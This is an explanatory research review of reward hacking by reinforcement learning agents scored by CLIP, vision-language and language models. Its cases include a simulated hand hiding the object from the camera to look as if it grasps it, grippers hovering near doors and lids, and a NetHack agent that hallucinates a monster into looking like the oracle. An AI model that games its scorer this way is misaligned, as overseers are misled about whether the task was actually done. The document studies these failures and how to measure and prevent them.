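# How reinforcement learning agents exploit rewards from language models and vision-language models

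## How does a pretrained model become a reward, and what counts as exploiting it?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The reward stands for the task, so a robot that should close a pot receives more reward for behaviour that gets the pot closed. For most of the field's history, people wrote the rules that produced the reward. Since the early 2020s, researchers have increasingly used large pretrained models instead, either language models or vision-language models, which process images together with text. This saves a great deal of work, but a program trained to raise a model's score may learn behaviour that scores well and leaves the pot open. This is usually called reward hacking, and a behaviour of this kind is called an exploit.

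The learning program is the agent. At each time step the world around it is in some state (where the lid is, where the pot is, how the arm's joints are bent). The agent receives an observation of that state, often a camera image, and takes an action. The rule that maps observations to actions is the policy, in practice a neural network. After each action comes a reward $r_t$. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later ones count for less:

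$$G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. If the instruction is "put the lid on the pot", the sentence and the pot affect that adjustment only through the returns.

### Why replace a hand-written reward?

A hand-written reward for the lid would subtract the distance between lid and rim at every step, and add a bonus once the lid rests on the pot with the gripper open. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, illustrates this older practice with a nearly identical case, a bowl on a plate. The survey criticizes the practice because the effort grows with every task a general-purpose robot has to attempt. Computing the distance also requires the lid's coordinates, which a simulator can supply but a single camera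 in a real kitchen can't without extra sensing.

For some tasks, it is hard to write a reward function at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, which are hard to express as a function of a robot's sensors. OpenAI's post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), compares two ways of getting a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward in code, and it worked. But the robot's backflip was much more elegant when it learned from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took a person less than an hour.

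Agents can also exploit rewards written by hand. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent's reward was the game score, so it learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

Human judgement could replace a coded reward, but agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch. A pretrained model can evaluate all of it. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid to kneel by giving a model little more than the phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling".

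### Four kinds of scorer

A scorer is any pretrained or learned model, or any code written by one, whose output serves as the agent's reward. The four main kinds differ a good deal in what their scores mean.

A contrastive scorer measures how closely an image matches a text. The standard example is CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding), the other does the same for an image, and training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. With $f$ for the text network and $g$ for the image network:

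$$r_t=\frac{f(\text{text})\cdot g(\text{image}_t)}{\lVert f(\text{text})\rVert\,\lVert g(\text{image}_t)\rVert}$$

In the running example, the text might be "a lid on a pot", and each camera frame gets its own score. The score measures how closely a frame resembles the phrase relative to other frames, not whether the task is done, and everything in the frame affects it, including the countertop. Rocamonde and colleagues partly address this with goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second, neutral description to filter out irrelevant parts of the image embedding. With a video network in place of $g$, the same calculation scores a whole sequence of frames.

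A generative scorer answers a question in words or numbers. Someone shows the model the frames of an episode and asks, "Is the lid on the pot?" The simplest reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *VLAW* (2026), a method for improving robot policies, started from this arrangement, found the model too ready to answer yes, and switched to reading off the probability that the model assigned to the word:

$$r = 1 \ \text{ if } \ P(\text{yes}\mid \text{video, question}) > 0.8, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

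The stricter rule substantially reduced the number of failed attempts that counted as successes. Other generative scorers estimate progress on the task. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained a model to write out its reasoning about recent frames and then give a progress estimate $p_t$ between −100 and 100. A lid halfway to the pot might correctly score 40. The reward is $r_t=\psi\,\mathrm{clip}(p_t,-c,c)$, the estimate cut off at $\pm c$ and rescaled by $\psi$. They also tried potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score instead of its level, and found the plain estimate sufficient.

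In a preference-distilled reward the large model never scores anything directly. It receives two images or captions and picks the one that better fits the task: in which of these is the lid closer to being on the pot? A much smaller network $R$ then learns to reproduce the choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{e^{R(a)}}{e^{R(a)}+e^{R(b)}}$$

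Training adjusts $R$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and the agent then collects $R$ as its reward. RL-VLM-F, one of the methods in the survey by Liang and colleagues, uses pairs of images for this, while Motif, a system for the dungeon game NetHack, uses captions of game events. The learned reward has no natural zero and no value that marks the task as done. Liang and colleagues point out that its values are meaningful only as a ranking of items like those it was trained on. If no training pair showed a lid leaning against the side of the pot, the reward for that state is a guess.

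Reward code is a function that a language model writes once, before training or between rounds of it, from the instruction and a list of the variables available in the simulator. Liang and colleagues cite three systems that work this way: Eureka, Text2Reward and Language to Rewards. For the lid, a model might produce this:

```python
reward = -dist(lid, pot_rim) + 10 * (dist(lid, pot_rim) < 0.02)
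```

The code uses coordinates, so a blocked camera doesn't affect it. Anyone can also inspect it, unlike an embedding. But the line above gives its bonus even to an arm that holds the lid one centimetre over the rim and never lets go.

The hovering lid is also a useful test case for the other scorers. In a single frame from the side, it may look like a lid on a pot, so the contrastive score could be high. A generative scorer might answer yes, especially if the gripper hides the gap. The distilled network would probably score the hovering lid above a lid on the table, which is correct, but it would score it below a finished job only if the large model could tell the two apart. All four scorers can therefore give too much reward for the same unfinished task, but for different reasons, and a fix that works for one, such as a second camera, does nothing for another.

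### When is a wrong score an exploit?

An exploit is behaviour that training reinforces because it scores well, even though the task is not done. A scoring error alone is not an exploit. *RoboReward* (2026), a study of vision-language models as rewards for robots, describes an episode that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for such assessments, gave the episode five out of five. This false positive would become an exploit if training on such scores made the policy more likely to hold the toy above the towel instead of placing it there.

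*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap, $\Delta = r^{*}-\tilde r$, between the true objective $r^{*}$ and the reward $\tilde r$ that stands in for it. It defines reward hacking as optimization that systematically favours outputs that maximize $\tilde r$ while degrading $r^{*}$, and cites a formal version in which expected true reward must strictly fall. Requiring a fall suits a language model that was good to begin with, but it suits a robot that starts from random movements poorly, because the robot has no performance to lose. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model scored an agent on a simulated assembly task called Assemble-Nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. True reward did not fall, because it was never above zero, yet this was clearly an exploit. The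 definition at the start of this passage therefore requires only that the reinforced behaviour leave the task undone.

Applying it requires measuring both perceived success and true success. Perceived success is success according to the scorer. True success is whether the task was done, as measured independently of the scorer by the simulator's state, a task metric or a human check. Schroeder and colleagues plot one against the other, and the four combinations for the lid are as follows.

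| | True success high | True success low |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived success high | The lid is on the pot and the score is high | Exploit: the arm learns to hold the lid over the pot, and the score is high |
| Perceived success low | Missed success: the lid is on the pot and the score stays low | Signal-limited failure: the lid stays on the table and the score hardly moves |

The two right-hand cells are the failures that Schroeder and colleagues distinguish. In their experiments, general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly in the upper cell, while their own SOLE-R1 failed more often in the lower. However, their measure of perceived success averages the maximum progress that the scorer predicted, so failures can be counted as exploits when the scorer is merely erratic and gives one stray high value in an otherwise reasonable series. Scores in the lower left cell matter less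 for exploitation, but they weaken the signal that would teach a robot to repeat a correct action. *RoboReward* reports a robot that pulled a drawer open, as it should have, and scored two out of five.

A signal-limited failure is easy to mistake for an exploit if one looks only at the robot, because it fails at the task in both cases. In a signal-limited failure, perceived and true success both stay low because the score is too flat or too noisy to learn from. Rocamonde and colleagues reported what looks like an example in MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car has to get up a hill. The CLIP score peaked in roughly the right place, but its slope was so irregular that no agent learned the task until the researchers gave the scene more realistic textures. The agent had not found a wrong behaviour that scored well. A stronger learning algorithm might have helped here, whereas with an exploitable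 scorer it may simply find the exploit sooner.

Sometimes the scorer is right and the instruction is inadequate. A robot arm told to "put the lid on the pot" has done so even if the lid is upside down or the arm knocked out half the soup on the way. Rocamonde and colleagues list two separate ways a reward can go wrong: the text may contain too little about what the person intended, or the model may generalize poorly from adequate text. A rough test is to give a careful person the same instruction and a full view of the scene. If that person would also say "done", the problem is the instruction. Many writers use "reward hacking" for both problems, and Dharna and colleagues apply it to CoastRunners even though the game counted its points correctly. The two problems are hardest to separate in reward code, where a language model has turned the instruction into a formula. "Put the lid on the pot"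 surely implies letting go of the lid, so code that omits the release is a faulty scorer. People could disagree about whether the instruction also implies "right way up".

A policy that has not finished learning can look like an exploit. A robot arm holding a lid over a pot may be stuck there for good or may be a thousand episodes away from lowering it, and a single frame looks the same either way. Training curves can distinguish the two, because true success eventually rises with the score if the policy is unfinished, but not if it is exploiting the reward, even when the score rises or stays near its ceiling. The table is filled in from one moment of training, so it cannot separate an unfinished policy from a signal-limited one, and both may fall in the lower right cell.

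### The gripper in front of the camera

Agents exploited learned rewards before pretrained models were used as scorers. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry recipe above, but a person made the comparisons that a large model now makes. The person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward network learned from these choices, and the agent trained on the network's output while the person compared new clips. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. OpenAI reported that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

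The person saw the scene from a single viewpoint, from which a hand grasping an object looks nearly the same as a hand floating in front of it. The person's choices, and the network fitted to them, therefore rewarded both, although floating in front takes much less motor skill. The post's description of policies that "trick the evaluators" fits the result, but the training procedure doesn't require the agent to have any notion of an evaluator. The remedy was to add thick white lines to the scene so that people could estimate depth, while leaving the learning algorithm unchanged.

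The evidence for this case is anecdotal, consisting of one sentence and a short animation, with no count of how often it happened. Christiano and colleagues document a second case more systematically. In these tests, a program that knew the game's true reward replaced the human judge. When the program supplied all its comparisons at the start of training, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward network had captured only part of the true reward because it had learned from play that differed from what the agent later produced. Collecting comparisons throughout training guarded against this.

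Most of this also applies when the judge is a model, including the problem of a limited view. An arm can block the camera's view of the pot whether a person or a network receives the image. A model can be worse than a person at reporting that it can't judge what it sees. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that they could not compare two clips, and threw those pairs out. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on videos of real robots and found none that signalled when the view needed to judge the outcome was missing, so the agent gets a score anyway.

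The Pong problem also applies here, because a pretrained scorer is normally frozen before the agent takes its first step. Asking a model for fresh comparisons during training is easy, but they come from the same model, and as Wang and colleagues note of AI feedback in general, the reward inherits the supervising model's blind spots. These may differ from people's blind spots. People looking at the monkey above the towel could see that it was not clearly placed, so an aid designed for human eyes, like the white lines, may not help a network.

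In the 2017 method, someone had to look at the clips, because their choices were the source of the reward. When a model provides the reward instead, an agent can train from start to finish without anyone watching. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore call it crucial to monitor such agents independently of the feedback that trained them.

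## What do agents do when CLIP scores each frame?

Rocamonde and colleagues trained humanoid agents on eight tasks in a 2023 experiment that later papers often use as the baseline for CLIP rewards. One of the researchers watched the trained agents and judged by eye whether each had done its task. The agents succeeded completely on five tasks, failed completely on two and had mixed results on one. The published results don't establish whether the failing agents were exploiting CLIP, and the evidence on later agents is only a little clearer.

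### Eight poses for a simulated humanoid

The humanoid is a jointed figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The environment has a built-in reward for standing up, based on the height of the body's centre of mass, but not for sitting in the lotus position. Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one sentence for each of eight poses and replaced the built-in reward with the CLIP score of each frame. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps.

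| Pose | Text given to CLIP | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
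| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |
| One leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |

These were the first sentences the researchers tried. For the last three poses, they also tried other wordings and training settings, with little improvement.

To measure the success rate for each pose, the researchers trained with four random seeds, took the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward and collected 100 episodes from it. One author labelled how long the humanoid held the pose in each episode, and an episode counted as a success if the humanoid held it for at least half of the time steps. So 100 percent for kneeling means that training produced one policy that kneels reliably, but it doesn't show how often training produces such a policy. On their project page, Rocamonde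 and colleagues warn that numbers based on human labels might be misleading, and they provide videos so that readers can judge for themselves.

Selecting the policy by its CLIP reward made sense here, because someone who couldn't measure true success would have to select it the same way. If the policy with the highest CLIP reward fails at the task, either the score is wrong or training never found the behaviour that deserves the highest score.

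The half-the-steps rule also lets an agent pass if it reaches the pose and then collapses. A reader commenting on a LessWrong post that summarized *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023) remarked that the agents usually fell over after reaching the position. The team replied that the CLIP reward typically dropped when an agent fell, so a policy that stayed in position would have earned more. If so, the falls were a failure of the learning algorithm and not an exploit. Starting with short episodes and lengthening them made the agents fall less, but the team left this out of the final experiments because it wanted to show that standard algorithms were enough.

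### Arms that almost cross

Published descriptions of what the failing agents did instead are short. Lindner and colleagues write that the robot could briefly stand on one leg or cross its arms, but not competently. The rating criteria may suggest other poses the agents reached. Hands that touched without crossing did not count as crossed arms, and hands on the chest did not count as hands on hips. The rater may have written these rules after seeing such poses, but there is no tally of how often they occurred.

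A near miss could score almost as well as the goal. For example, a humanoid standing with its hands together in front of its chest matches most of the description "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed", because it is a robot, it is standing, and its arms are in roughly the right place. CLIP reduces the whole match to a single similarity score, and this pose differs from the goal only in a small patch of the image around the forearms.

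Training can favour the near miss even if CLIP ranks the poses correctly. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that standing with the hands together scores 0.30 per step, crossing the arms properly scores 0.31, and lying on the floor scores 0.20. An agent that tries to cross its arms will sometimes lose its balance and fall. If it spends more than about 9 percent of its time on the floor, it gets less reward than one that always stands with its hands together.

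Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures to the limits of the CLIP models they had. Standing with hands on hips or arms crossed looks much like ordinary standing, and they conjecture that CLIP could not detect such subtle differences. They suspect that standing on one leg failed because the humanoid's feet are round, which may make the pose very hard or even impossible to hold. In the blog post, they add that they were somewhat surprised to find little evidence of reward hacking.

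One could also describe the crossed-arms agent as exploiting its reward, since it ended up in a different pose from the one requested and the policy tested was the one with the highest CLIP reward. This reading is compatible with blaming a limitation of CLIP, because that limitation would have caused the exploit. The failure may instead have been signal-limited, with CLIP giving nearly the same score to every arrangement of the arms. The agent would then have learned to stand, which the score did reward, while its arms ended up in an arbitrary position.

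Comparing the failing policy's CLIP score with that of a humanoid whose arms are properly crossed would largely settle whether the policy exploited CLIP. If the failing policy scored at least as high, the fault was in CLIP's scoring. If the proper pose scored clearly higher, training failed to find or hold it. Rocamonde and colleagues published human labels for the failing policies, but they compared CLIP scores for goal and non-goal images only for kneeling. Their code is public, so the test would be easy to run. Without it, crossed arms is a plausible but undemonstrated exploit. The one-leg task is weaker evidence still, since training might have failed there even with a perfect scorer.

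### A larger model and a more realistic picture

Rocamonde and colleagues studied kneeling in more detail, using four CLIP models of different sizes. The success rate was 0 percent with the three smaller models (RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14) and 100 percent with ViT-bigG-14, the largest CLIP model available to the public in 2023. The scores' agreement with human labels, measured by EPIC distance, improved gradually with model size, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have had trouble predicting which model would work.

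Lindner and colleagues mention that preliminary experiments with smaller models produced some behaviour that looked like reward hacking, and that it disappeared entirely with bigger models. This is the closest they come to reporting an exploit, but the post doesn't describe the behaviour, and a success rate of 0 percent could also be a signal-limited failure rather than reward hacking.

The simulation's appearance affected success almost as much as the model did. In the original environment, with its default colours and a camera that follows the humanoid, the kneeling agent succeeded in 36 percent of episodes. Making the colours of the figure and background more realistic raised this to 91 percent. Adding a fixed camera, pointing slightly downwards, raised it to 100 percent. The instruction and the body stayed the same throughout, so a reward that measured only kneeling should not have depended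 on the colours. The researchers did not try the new camera with the old colours, so it is hard to say how much the camera alone would have helped.

Goal-baseline regularization, the technique from section 1 that adds a neutral description, is an attempt to remove such influences from the score itself. For the humanoid the description was "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf g$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf s$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the current image, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf g$. The reward is

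$$R(\mathbf s)=1-\tfrac12\left\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf s+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf s-\mathbf g\right\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf s$ is the point on the line closest to $\mathbf s$, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0$ the projection drops out. Since both vectors have length 1, $\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf s-\mathbf g\rVert^2=1-\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf g$, and the reward is the ordinary cosine similarity. With $\alpha=1$, only the image's position along the line counts. If a change in floor colour moves the embedding at right angles to the line, it no longer affects the reward. Intermediate values remove part of the influence, which is a hedge against the possibility that the line misses something relevant.

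For kneeling, this regularization brought the scores closer to the human labels, especially with the smaller models. Agents still failed at the three hard poses. Rocamonde and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Performance at 0.2 was about the same as without regularization, and it was worse at the higher values. They suggest that regularization may help small models more than large ones, or that the improvement was too slight to affect the agents' behaviour noticeably. A thorough study would have required more human labelling than they were able to do.

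The choice of baseline sentence may also have contributed. The line from "a humanoid robot" to "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" represents both standing and crossing the arms, so projecting onto it would still reward the agent for merely standing. The baseline "a humanoid robot standing up" would isolate the arms better, but the published list of prompts doesn't include it.

### Frozen poses and other bodies

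A success rate of 100 percent on one simulated body did not carry over to another. Luo, He and colleagues (2024), in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, proposed a different kind of scorer and reran the CLIP reward for comparison. They used the same large model but a different learning algorithm, and they trained a different simulated humanoid and a dog. For standing, where a true reward exists, the CLIP agent did well, with a return of 247 against 288 for an agent trained on the true reward. For the other poses, 25 paid participants watched videos and said whether they matched the text. A majority accepted the CLIP agent's lotus position and splits but rejected its kneeling and the dog's attempt at standing. The prompt had also changed, to "a person kneeling", so it's unclear whether the body, the algorithm or the wording made the difference.

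For the walking task, the researchers used ViCLIP, a relative of CLIP that embeds short videos, and gave it eight frames at a time. The dog learned to hold one pose indefinitely instead of walking. The humanoid stepped sideways with a lopsided posture. Its return on the true walking reward, which is computed from the simulator's sensors, was 26, against 275 for an agent trained on that reward. Yet most participants who watched the video agreed that it matched "a person walking".

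We would expect agents scored on single frames to freeze in one pose. Running, for example, alternates between several leg positions, and one of them will resemble the word "running" more than the others. The agent gets the highest reward for each frame by staying in that position, or as near to it as gravity allows. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) makes this argument and reports results that partly support it. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks with a maximum return of 1000, the paper compares agents that received only the task reward with agents that also received a CLIP score.

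| Task | Task reward only | Task reward plus CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 648 | 15 |
| Climb stairs | 283 | 45 |
| Walk on a slide | 515 | 163 |
| Walk | 511 | 535 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 |
| Balance (simple) | 257 | 654 |
| Sit (simple) | 822 | 294 |

Performance on running collapsed. The gains in standing and balancing fit the idea that single frames suit tasks with one correct pose, but sitting also has one correct pose, and the CLIP score made it much worse. The results are average returns over three seeds, so we can't tell from them what the agents that failed to run did instead. Two details of the set-up also complicate the results. The CLIP model was ViT-H-14, which had failed to teach kneeling in 2023. And to save computation, the researchers scored only some of the episodes and fitted a reward model to the scores, so errors in that model may have added to CLIP's.

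Beyond these cases, few papers describe degenerate poses under CLIP rewards in detail. Papers usually report only returns or success rates, so readers can't tell whether an agent exploited the reward or failed because the reward signal was too weak to learn from.

### A gripper that never touches the handle

Robot manipulation offers a better view of the problem, because the simulator can report whether the door is open. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. The environment gives a reward of 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise, which makes learning slow, since an arm that moves at random will rarely open a door. The usual way to speed it up is to add a similarity score at every step:

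$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\rho\, r_t^{\text{VLM}}$$

Here $r_t^{\text{VLM}}$ is the cosine similarity from section 1, and $\rho$ is a small weight, set to 0.05 in these experiments. Most of the experiments used LIV, a CLIP-style contrastive model adapted to robotics, but the researchers repeated the main comparison with CLIP itself.

Plots of the gripper's path show that when the task was to close a window, the gripper moved close to the window and stayed there without touching the handle. When the task was to open a door, the gripper moved to where it would have been after opening the door, again without touching the handle. An image of this final position differs from an image of the finished task only in that the door is still closed.

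Fu and colleagues describe the door agent as stuck in a local minimum. Small changes in its behaviour would lower its reward, even if a quite different behaviour, such as grasping the handle and pulling, would eventually raise it. They write that these policies trained on the similarity score alone, but the caption of the same figure also mentions the task reward. This discrepancy hardly matters for the door, because the arm never opened it during training and so never received the task reward. An agent in this position may well be exploiting its scorer, but the plot shows only where the gripper went, not the score it received there.

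They also recorded 50 episodes from a policy that could move the arm but had a success rate of zero, and compared its scores with those of an expert policy. Some of the failed states scored as high as the expert's moment of success, and a few scored higher. These are false positives in the strict sense. Because they came from a half-trained policy, they show that the scores could be exploited, but not that training had exploited them.

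FuRL, the method that gives the paper its title, has two parts. The researchers call the first reward alignment. They freeze the contrastive model and put a small trainable network on top of each of its two embeddings. The networks learn from pairs of images in which one, $o^+$, ought to score higher than the other, $o^-$:

$$\ell(o^+,o^-)=\max\bigl(0,\; r^{\text{VLM}}(o^-)-r^{\text{VLM}}(o^+)+\delta\bigr)$$

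The loss is zero once the better image in a pair scores higher by at least the margin $\delta$. An image from a successful episode should score higher than one from a failed episode, and a later image in a successful episode should score higher than an earlier one. These pairs don't exist until the first success, so before then the method ranks failed images by their similarity to a picture of the goal.

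An agent stuck beside the door still never produces a success to learn from. The second part, relay training, therefore adds another agent that learns only from the task reward. The two take turns controlling the arm within an episode, switching every 50 to 200 steps, and store their experience in a shared memory. If one agent has followed the score into a corner, the other can move the arm out. The relay ends once they have collected enough successful experience.

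| Training | Average success over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 37% |
| Similarity score only, with or without goal-baseline regularization | 0% |
| Task reward plus LIV score | 28% |
| The same, with relay training | 54% |
| FuRL (relay training and reward alignment) | 76% |

Adding the raw LIV score made the agent perform worse than it did with no score. In the door task, its success rate fell from 50 percent to 0. CLIP's score neither hurt nor helped on average. Success averaged 38 percent with CLIP and 70 percent with FuRL. Both parts of FuRL, reward alignment and relay training, contributed. With reward alignment but no relay training, the agent failed completely at opening the door and at pressing a button from above. No method solved the two tasks that required picking up an object and placing it somewhere.

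The improvement shrinks when the goal moves between episodes. The task reward alone then reached 50 percent, relay training 57 and FuRL 65. More importantly, both parts of FuRL need the simulator to signal when the task is done. Reward alignment uses this signal to separate successes from failures, and the relay partner has no other reward. FuRL is therefore useful for learning faster from a success signal that is reliable but infrequent. Pretrained scorers are attractive when nobody has written a test for success, and FuRL would then need another source for that signal.

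### When CLIP reward and true reward rise together

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, late 2023) is the best evidence that CLIP rewards can work as intended. The Google DeepMind team trained agents only on CLIP's output and also recorded the true reward. Some agents had to find, lift or move objects in a simulated house, and others had to open apps on an emulated Android phone.

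They did not use the raw similarity. For an image $o$ and a goal $l$, they compared the goal's score with the scores of other goals $l'$ from the same set of tasks. With $f$ for the text network and $g$ for the image network, as before:

$$p(l\mid o)=\frac{\exp\bigl(f(l)\cdot g(o)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\bigl(f(l')\cdot g(o)/\tau\bigr)}, \qquad r=1 \text{ if } p(l\mid o)>\beta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

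The constant $\tau$ controls how much small differences count, and $\beta$ is the threshold for success. A phone screen therefore earns the reward for "calculator" only if it matches that description clearly better than those of the other apps. The humanoid's reward included no such comparison. If it had compared "a humanoid robot standing up" with "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed", an agent that was merely standing might have received nothing. But CLIP would still have had to distinguish the two poses, which is presumably harder than telling Gmail from a calculator.

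In both environments, the true reward rose as the agents maximized the CLIP reward. Among models of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the larger ones were more accurate on recorded episodes and produced better agents. The wording "Screenshot of [app] on Android" also worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP learned from captions that describe pictures rather than give commands.

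Baumli and colleagues also found a systematic gap between the CLIP reward and the true reward, which they attribute to CLIP's inaccuracy. They report no reward hacking within their training budget, but their definition, like the formal one in section 1, requires the true reward to fall. An agent that learned to collect some of its CLIP reward from false positives would not count as hacking the reward as long as its true reward was also improving. The gap is therefore compatible with a modest amount of exploitation. It could also arise without exploitation, because the plots compare CLIP reward on the training goals with true reward on held-out test goals, and agents usually do worse on goals they have not practised.

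## What happened when NetHack agents were rewarded for event captions?

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play the game NetHack with a reward based on text instead of images. They asked a language model to compare messages that appear on screen during the game, and used its choices to reward the agents. In one of the best-described exploits in research on pretrained scorers, an agent officially completed a very hard task in about 30 percent of its attempts while hardly ever leaving the first level of the dungeon. The fault lay in a rule that people had written, though the language model's choices probably made it possible for the agent to find the exploit.

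### Turning game messages into a reward

NetHack is a 1987 game in which the player guides a hero through a dungeon, fetches an amulet from the bottom and carries it back to the entrance. The dungeon contains hundreds of kinds of monster. The game generates a new dungeon for each attempt, and a player whose hero dies has to start over. On 10 to 20 percent of screens, the game prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!", "The door opens." or "It's solid stone." Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions, so they didn't need a model that can interpret images.

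To collect messages, the researchers trained an ordinary agent for a billion steps to raise the in-game score, saved 100 episodes after every 100 million steps, and repeated this with ten random seeds. They drew 500,000 pairs of observations from these episodes and gave the two messages in each pair to Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. They prompted the model to draw on information about NetHack from its training and to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. The model then analysed both messages and chose one or neither.

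A small network $R$ learned to reproduce these choices. It processes the text of the message character by character and receives nothing else, neither the map nor the hero's health. With the Bradley–Terry probabilities from section 1, and with $y$ for Llama's answer about messages $a$ and $b$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\mathbb 1[y=a]\log P(a\succ b)+\mathbb 1[y=b]\log P(b\succ a)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb 1[y=\varnothing]\bigl(\log P(a\succ b)+\log P(b\succ a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

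Each $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. When Llama chose one message, the loss falls as $R$ scores that message further above the other. When Llama chose neither ($y=\varnothing$), the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal.

The researchers then rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a message $m$, the agent receives

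$$r_{\text{caption}}(m)=\frac{\mathbb 1[R(m)\ge\epsilon]\;R(m)}{N(m)^{\beta}}$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median score, so scores in the lower half give no reward. This removes some of the noise caused by Llama's mistakes. $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the episode, and $\beta$ is 3. The second "You kill the newt!" therefore gives an eighth of the first one's reward, and the third gives a twenty-seventh.

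Some agents trained on this caption reward alone, and others trained on a weighted sum of it and the task's own reward. When the task was to raise the in-game score, agents trained on the caption reward alone surprisingly scored higher than agents trained on the score itself.

### An oracle on the first level

The oracle is a character who lives several levels down. In the oracle task, the environment pays 50 when the agent reaches the oracle and nothing before that, so an agent has to survive a long descent before it learns that there is anything to gain. Agents trained on this reward alone made no progress. Agents trained on the sum of the task reward and the caption reward succeeded in about 30 percent of episodes. (Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, put it at 40 percent.)

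Klissarov and colleagues then examined how the agent played and found that it stayed on the first level, surviving for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse. A hallucinating hero sees monsters as other monsters, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then looked for a monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the hero survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle, and the environment marked the task complete.

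Waiting for a monster to look like the oracle is difficult because NetHack has nearly 400 kinds of monster. If each appearance is equally likely on every turn, the hero has to stay beside one monster for about 140 turns to have a 30 percent chance of seeing it look like the oracle at least once. A beginner's character won't often survive that long next to a hostile monster. The hero starts the game with a pet, which would be safer to stand beside, but Klissarov and colleagues don't mention whether the agent used it.

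The caption reward might have made the agent fight instead of wait, because killing monsters produces some of the highest-scoring messages. But the weights heavily favoured the oracle task. Its reward of 50 had a weight of 10, for a total of 500. The caption reward had a weight of 0.1, so a new message that scored two standard deviations above the mean added only 0.2. Once the agent had found the trick a few times during training, no realistic number of kills could earn as much, even allowing for the discount on later rewards.

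### What exactly was fooled?

The mistake was in the environment's success check, which tested whether a nearby character looked like the oracle instead of whether it was the oracle. Llama had compared its messages before the agent took its first step, and it was never prompted to judge whether the hero had found the oracle. The network $R$ could not have detected the hallucination from the game's status line, because the word "Hallu" appears at the bottom of the screen and $R$ received only the message.

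So this famous exploit of a language-model reward is, strictly speaking, an exploit of a hand-written rule, as in CoastRunners. It also shows that a simulator's success signal can be a poor measure of true success. The signal showed a 30 percent success rate when the true rate must have been close to zero, and researchers found the difference only by inspecting the agent's play.

The caption reward made agents more skilled at the game. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on it alone killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer than agents trained on the game's score. An agent that has to wait thousands of turns for a yellow mold needs all of this. The caption reward may also have contributed to the trick more directly, because the highest-scoring messages they list include "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?", which the game displays when a hero standing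 over a corpse tries to eat. The reward thus encouraged agents to kill monsters and start eating them, the first two steps of the trick. Klissarov and colleagues don't make this connection, and they didn't test what happens without the corpse messages.

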